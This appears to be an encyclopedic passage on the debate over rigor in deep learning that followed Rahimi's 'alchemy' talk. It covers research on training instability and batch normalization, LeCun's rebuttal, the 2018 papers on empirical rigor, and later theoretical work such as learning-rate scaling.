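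Later experiments confirmed that differences this small can change the outcome of training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes training the same network twice with all randomness fixed, but with one first-layer weight changed in the second run by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two networks ended up substantially different. *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022) isolates rounding as the cause. Two runs with identical arithmetic had the same accuracy at every checkpoint. Rescaling by powers of two, which adds no rounding error, also left the results unchanged, while scale factors that did add rounding error changed the course of training.

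Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that very small changes early in training reliably sent otherwise identical runs to different minima of the loss, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on.

This supports the two reports that Rahimi and Recht kept. However, a different solution is not necessarily worse. The network with the altered weight still classified 90.12% of its test examples correctly, far from the collapse described in the email. The instability mostly makes experiments harder to interpret, since a small difference between two networks may come from rounding rather than from the change the researcher wanted to test.

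### Batch normalization and internal covariate shift

Batch normalization is a step that engineers insert between the layers of a network to make training faster. In training, the network processes examples in small batches. Batch normalization takes each unit's values over the batch, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8, for instance, become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another, β, so it can restore the original scale if that works better.

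Ioffe and Szegedy, at Google, introduced the technique in *Batch Normalization* (2015). With it, their image classifier matched the accuracy of the original version in one-fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed the speed-up to reducing internal covariate shift, which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations (the outputs of its units) caused by its weights changing during training. When the early layers change, the later layers receive different inputs and have to readjust. They argued that batch normalization reduces this problem by fixing the mean and variance of those inputs.

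In the talk, Rahimi asked what internal covariate shift was, why reducing it should speed up training, and what evidence there was that batch normalization reduced it. He said the technique had become a foundation of the field and researchers knew almost nothing about it. According to the addendum, he had also meant to say that it works amazingly well, but he left that sentence out because of "stage panic", which made the passage sound dismissive. According to course notes from the University of Toronto, people often cite batch normalization as the standard example of alchemy in deep learning.

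In May 2018, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues published experiments on these points in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They cited the talk and thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. They trained an image classifier without batch normalization, with it, and with random noise added after each normalization. The noise had a new mean and variance at every training step, so the later layers received even less stable inputs than in the network without batch normalization. If batch normalization sped up training by stabilizing these inputs, the noise should have removed the speed-up. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training at all.

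The noise that Santurkar and colleagues added fluctuated at random, whereas Ioffe and Szegedy had been concerned with a shift caused by training itself. Santurkar's group therefore measured that shift too. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers, to see how much the layer's task had changed. Networks with batch normalization had about as much shift by this measure as those without, and often more. A 25-layer linear network trained far better with batch normalization, even though its gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated. Without batch normalization, the gradients hardly changed.

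Their own explanation was that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights change. The gradient then remains a good guide over a longer distance, and training can take larger steps. They observed this in their networks and proved a bound for a single normalized layer. If g is the gradient with respect to a unit's values before normalization, and ĝ is the same gradient in the normalized network, then

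‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − two terms that are never negative)

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's values over the batch. The bound guarantees a gentler slope if σ is at least as large as γ. If σ is much smaller, the factor γ²/σ² exceeds 1 and the slope may become steeper.

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) reached a compatible result with a different experiment in *Understanding Batch Normalization*. Their 110-layer image classifier with batch normalization trained in 165 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. When they removed the normalization, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took roughly 2,400 passes. The normalized network did no better than the unnormalized one when they trained it at 0.0001 too, so most of the benefit came from the larger steps that batch normalization allows.

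They also found that the unnormalized network could not take such steps because, during an update that was too large, its activations grew from layer to layer until the loss diverged. Normalizing only the last layer's output raised the usable learning rate to 0.03 and gave about two-thirds of the accuracy gain.

In 2018, Santurkar and colleagues included a lemma according to which batch normalization places the best weights closer to the starting point. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refuted it with one neuron and three data points. They started the neuron at the best weights for the ordinary network, (1, 3). If the lemma were true, these weights would also be optimal for the normalized network and the gradient there would be zero, but it is (−0.34, 0.11). The counterexample shows only that the lemma is false in general, although the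 title suggests that batch normalization never helps at the start. It does not affect the 2018 experiments or the bound on the gradient.

There are now several competing theories of why batch normalization helps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the speed-up to separating each weight vector's length from its direction, which lets training adjust the two independently. Its proof of very fast convergence applies only to a simple model with normally distributed inputs. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, extended the smoothing account to deep networks. He proved that each normalization layer can reduce the network's sensitivity to changes in its weights and inputs, so that the sensitivity falls exponentially with the number of such layers. The proof also covers layer normalization, a related method common in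 language models.

A year later, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that batch normalization can instead make the worst-case sensitivity grow exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix can stretch its input. The two results are compatible because Than assumes that the values entering each normalization layer vary widely. Normalization divides by the standard deviation of those values, which shrinks differences when that deviation is large and magnifies them when it is small. Soleymani and colleagues start from two nearly identical batches, one of which varies slightly in directions where the other does not vary at all. Repeated normalization can amplify this variation until the two batches' outputs are far apart.

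They chose the weights to produce this worst case, so the proof does not show that trained networks usually behave this way. But they found a related weakness in trained image classifiers. Noise that added new directions of variation to an image lowered accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions. In one example, the network misread a handwritten digit after a change that people could barely see, but recognized it after a much more visible one.

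## LeCun's rebuttal and the dispute over rigor

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the day after the talk, as Synced (2017) reported. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that the field needed more understanding, but he thought that inventing new methods and tricks mattered too, and that criticizing a successful field because its theory had not caught up was dangerous.

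### Inventions that came before their theory

LeCun argued that working devices almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the airplane preceded aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He compared Rahimi's complaint to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out what limits its efficiency.

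Rahimi had told a similar story about the alchemists. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, he and Recht wrote that they had used "alchemy" to mean a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. The talk was harsher, because Rahimi had also brought up the alchemists' false theories. Still, he and LeCun agreed that practice often comes first.

LeCun and Rahimi differed over how to work before a full theory exists. LeCun's examples partly support Rahimi. Watt devised the separate condenser, his main improvement, after measuring how much steam a model engine wasted. The Wright brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel before their first powered flight. Watt and the Wrights lacked a full theory, but they ran the kind of controlled experiments Rahimi was asking for.

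Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, attacked LeCun's comparison on different grounds in a 2023 interview with VentureBeat. He said that earlier engineering rested on natural science, so engineers understood the underlying mechanisms. But the steam engine preceded the theory that explains it. As Robbert Dijkgraaf recounts in Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021), the laws of thermodynamics emerged from a long period of building and improving engines, and people shaped ships by experience for millennia before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion. Gilbert made a stronger point about scale. The same theory covers a dam across a stream and a dam across a river, but he saw no comparable theory for language models, which had grown larger than anyone knew how to investigate.

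### Guarantees and the streetlight

LeCun's most serious charge was that attitudes like Rahimi's had already done harm. He said the field had neglected neural networks for over ten years, although they worked well in many situations, because their loss is non-convex and training is not guaranteed to minimize it. Training an SVM is a convex problem, so a suitable algorithm is certain to find the lowest possible loss. Researchers turned to methods with proofs, including what he called "glorified template matching". He probably meant kernel machines, which compare each new point with stored examples.

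This is a good objection to banning methods without guarantees, which Rahimi had not proposed. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, he and Recht said that by rigor they meant above all "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". Their model was the experimental physicist, who runs controlled experiments to explain a complicated system. They complained that empiricism in machine learning had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked. They wanted more effort spent on justifying methods, but no less on inventing them.

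LeCun had some reason, however, to interpret the talk as a demand for theory. Rahimi had asked for simple theorems as well as simple experiments, and he had spoken fondly of the "rigor police", whose members were known for their theoretical work. Rahimi and Recht conceded in their addendum that the phrase had backfired. They said they had meant an inner voice, and that when they doubted an argument, they asked themselves whether they would be willing to present it to one of those researchers.

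Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, thought LeCun had argued against points Rahimi did not make. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, he agreed with LeCun that reviewers had once dismissed neural networks for lacking theoretical guarantees, but he thought they now made the opposite mistake of dismissing ideas that did not match the best benchmark scores. His example was the generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images by training one network to fool another. Huszár considered it a great idea, but he thought nobody could publish the original paper today because its images would look too poor.

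Huszár was comfortable with methods that had no theory, provided the evaluation was rigorous. He objected to adjusting a method until it works and then reporting the best of many runs. Suppose a change to a network has no real effect, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best of 20 runs will be about 0.56 points above the average run. If the researcher compares that best run with a single run of the old network, the useless change will usually look like an improvement.

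Huszár also wanted researchers to take theory seriously once it existed. He had found a theoretical flaw in scheduled sampling, a way to train text generators in which the program sometimes continues from its own output instead of the correct text. People replied that the method had won a competition, so it must be correct. Huszár thought it was still a problem if a method worked for reasons other than those its inventors gave.

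LeCun compared using only methods one can analyze to searching for lost car keys under a streetlight, knowing that they are somewhere else. The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak took up the image in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018). He agreed with LeCun when the goal is practical. Even Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined polynomial time as a standard for efficient algorithms, warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back useful algorithms that do not meet it. But Barak thought that someone who wants to understand the terrain should start where the light is good and extend it from there.

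Research on the two-layer linear network from Rahimi's talk fits Barak's description. Nobody needs such a network in practice, since a single matrix can compute the same function. But Saxe and his colleagues could solve its training exactly, and found that it learns strong modes before weak ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which nonlinear networks show a similar pattern, often learning simpler functions first.

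Existing theory does not always extend to real networks. Theorists also understand very wide networks whose hidden weights hardly move during training, but Simon and colleagues note that this model often greatly overstates how much data a real network needs, because the model's features never change.

### Who should close the gap

LeCun advised Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning instead of complaining that others did not. LeCun had been bringing mathematicians and deep learning researchers together at workshops for years and was organizing another for February 2018.

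In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that Moritz Hardt had given him the same advice as LeCun a year earlier. He had found it hard to make progress with a small group, and the talk was a plea for help. He thought the problem was one of teaching rather than a lack of theory, writing that "Math for math's sake won't help." In his view, newcomers hear about whole models but never about the small building blocks, so the field looks like magic to them. Rahimi suggested that LeCun had good intuition because he had run more experiments than almost anyone. He wanted people with that skill to pass it on through simple experiments and simple theorems.

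This answers LeCun, but it narrows the complaint Rahimi made in the talk. Better teaching can spread an explanation only if somebody has one. Researchers were already teaching an explanation of batch normalization, and the 2018 experiments gave good reason to doubt it. Rahimi also did not return to health care and civic debate, where he had asked for verifiable knowledge and where a few experts with excellent intuition would not be enough.

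Disagreement remained over how researchers should divide their time. LeCun said in 2018 that shifting too much effort from new techniques to understanding could slow innovation and discourage practical use. "It's not alchemy, it's engineering," he said. "Engineering is messy." Recht thought the field needed both kinds of work. The addendum's promise of more justification without less invention is hard to keep in the short run, because explaining old methods takes time away from inventing new ones. It is easier to keep over several years if explanations save other researchers from fruitless trial and error.

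### The 2018 papers on empirical rigor

Rahimi soon followed up on the talk with a short position paper, written with three co-authors. *Winner's Curse* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018) argued that standards for experiments had not kept up with the pace of new results. One of its examples was a leading translation program that translated English into German and French better and more efficiently after other researchers removed most of its complexity. Its designers evidently had not known what the extra parts contributed.

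They recommended ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure how much performance drops. A similar check in the 2007 paper could have shown whether the kernel or the feature map caused the gap on Forest Cover. They also recommended sliced analysis, which reports results separately for different kinds of cases. Suppose a new speech recognizer gets 910 of 1,000 test sentences right, up from 900. It has improved from 828 to 855 on the 900 sentences in the standard dialect but fallen from 72 to 55 on the 100 sentences in a rare dialect. The overall score alone would not show that the recognizer had become much worse for speakers of the rare dialect.

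In July 2018, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described four common faults of machine learning papers in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018).

Their main example of speculation presented as explanation was internal covariate shift. The batch normalization paper spoke of changes in the distribution of activations but never said how to measure them, and a later paper called the resulting difficulty "well-known". They cited a better model in the paper on dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. That paper speculated about a parallel with sexual reproduction, but only in a section labeled "Motivation".

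Gábor Melis and his colleagues had found that the gains from a series of supposedly better network designs came from more careful tuning. When all the designs were tuned equally, the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997, outperformed the newer ones.

**Mathiness** is mathematics that impresses readers without supporting the main claim. The paper that introduced the Adam optimizer included a convergence theorem for convex problems, although Adam was mainly used for non-convex ones, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Lipton recalled an experienced colleague advising him to add equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth.

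Some terms are misleading because they suggest more than the experiments show. A skin cancer classifier with "dermatologist-level" accuracy had matched doctors only on test images similar to its training data, while dermatologists have to cope with unpredictable changes. Other terms already had a different meaning. The batch normalization paper used "covariate shift" differently from statisticians, who use it for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and answers the same.

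The section on mathiness in Lipton and Steinhardt's "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" supports Rahimi's reply to LeCun, since a field that rewards equations for their own sake can have plenty of theorems and little understanding. Lipton and Steinhardt included examples from their own work, such as a theoretical discussion that Steinhardt added to a paper although it had little to do with the algorithm. But they chose examples to illustrate the faults and did not count how often the faults occur, so the paper cannot establish that they were becoming more common. They also cautioned that ablation studies sometimes require too much computation, and are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

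### Where the dispute stands in 2026

LeCun later moved somewhat closer to Rahimi's position. In February 2019, he spoke at a workshop called "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?" (program in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning*, 2019). In his abstract, he called empiricism a legitimate but inefficient method of investigation. He wrote that a theoretical foundation would greatly accelerate progress, and that the challenge was to find the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and intelligence. He still expected general theories to have limited practical use. He also still rejected the word alchemy, and in 2023 he mocked people who "readily dismiss bona fide engineering and empirical science as alchemy", VentureBeat reported.

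Recht gives benchmarks more credit than the talk did. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), he writes that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation", which he means as a description, not a recommendation. Researchers persuade others by predicting well on shared datasets. He credits one such competition, the ImageNet challenge in image recognition, with the field's turn to neural networks. If he is right, the benchmark contests Rahimi criticized helped end the neglect of neural networks that LeCun complained about. Recht is also wary of compulsory reforms. In *Metascience of Pull Requests* (2025), the only mandate he advocates is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models.

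*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences should have a regular place to publish corrections. One of its examples is a formula from an influential OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback. If a model writes n answers and keeps the best one, the formula gives the distance between the new distribution of answers and the old one as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Other researchers relied on this formula for years before a later paper showed that it is only an upper bound. For example, a model that always writes the same answer does not change when it keeps the best of four, but the formula gives a distance of 0.64.

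Simon and colleagues make the most detailed recent case for a theory. They cite Rahimi among those who wanted to make trial and error more systematic, and they write that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". But they argue that a theory is emerging that resembles mechanics in physics, with approximate laws for average behavior instead of guarantees for the worst case.

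One of their examples is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually find a good rate by trying several, and each trial on a large model takes a lot of computation. Trials on a small model take less, but with the standard setup the best rate falls as the network gets wider, so the best rate for a small model is too high for a wider one.

A rough calculation shows why. A unit adds up n inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight. If the starting weights are random and of size about 1/√n, positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the sum is of order 1. In a training step, Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. The gradient determines the signs of these changes, so their effects tend to add up instead of canceling, and the sum moves by about nη. At η = 0.001, the sum moves by about 0.26 at a width of 256, but by about 8.2 at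 a width of 8,192, which is far more than its original size. Making η proportional to 1/n keeps the change the same at every width.

The maximal update parameterization, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, extends this reasoning to all the layers of a network. Each learning rate is set to η₀ · nᶜ, where the exponent c is derived from theory and η₀ is found by experiments on a small model. In the calculation above, c is −1, so a rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00003 at width 8,192. The hidden layers of the smaller network have about a thousandth as many weights, so searching for η₀ there takes much less computation. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best value of η₀ stayed nearly constant as the width of a language model increased.

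The theory behind this method also draws on the limits of kernel machines. As a network gets wider, every scaling rule that keeps training stable and effective either freezes the hidden features, so that the network behaves like a kernel machine, or lets them keep adapting to the data. Yang and Hu chose the exponents that let the features adapt, since most tasks require it.

However, the proof applies to networks of unlimited width and does not fully explain why the method works at practical widths. Later studies suggest that the best learning rate depends largely on a few properties of the network that stabilize quickly as width grows. This partly answers Gilbert's objection about size, because engineers now have at least one rule that carries over from small models to large ones. The rule predicts a good training setting but does not predict what the large model can do.

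Another of their examples began with the sort of simple experiment that Rahimi wanted. For a bowl-shaped loss ½sw², gradient descent multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηs at each step, so w grows without limit if the curvature s is greater than 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and his colleagues trained ordinary networks, using all the training data at each step, and tracked the largest curvature of the loss. It rose to about 2/η and stayed there, yet the loss kept falling over time. Later work explained that training does not break down because, once the weights start to oscillate, the oscillation pushes them towards regions of lower curvature.

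Simon and colleagues write that test error falls at a predictable rate as models and datasets grow, but that nobody can reliably calculate this rate in advance for realistic models. No one knows why Adam and Muon train large language models better than plain gradient descent, either. Simon and colleagues also warn newcomers that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity, much as Lipton and Steinhardt complained eight years earlier.

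Some people in AI safety discussions distinguish between needing theory to make systems capable and needing it to make them safe. LeCun's successes with experiment bear mainly on capability. Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason to want a theory, since a technology that nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate.
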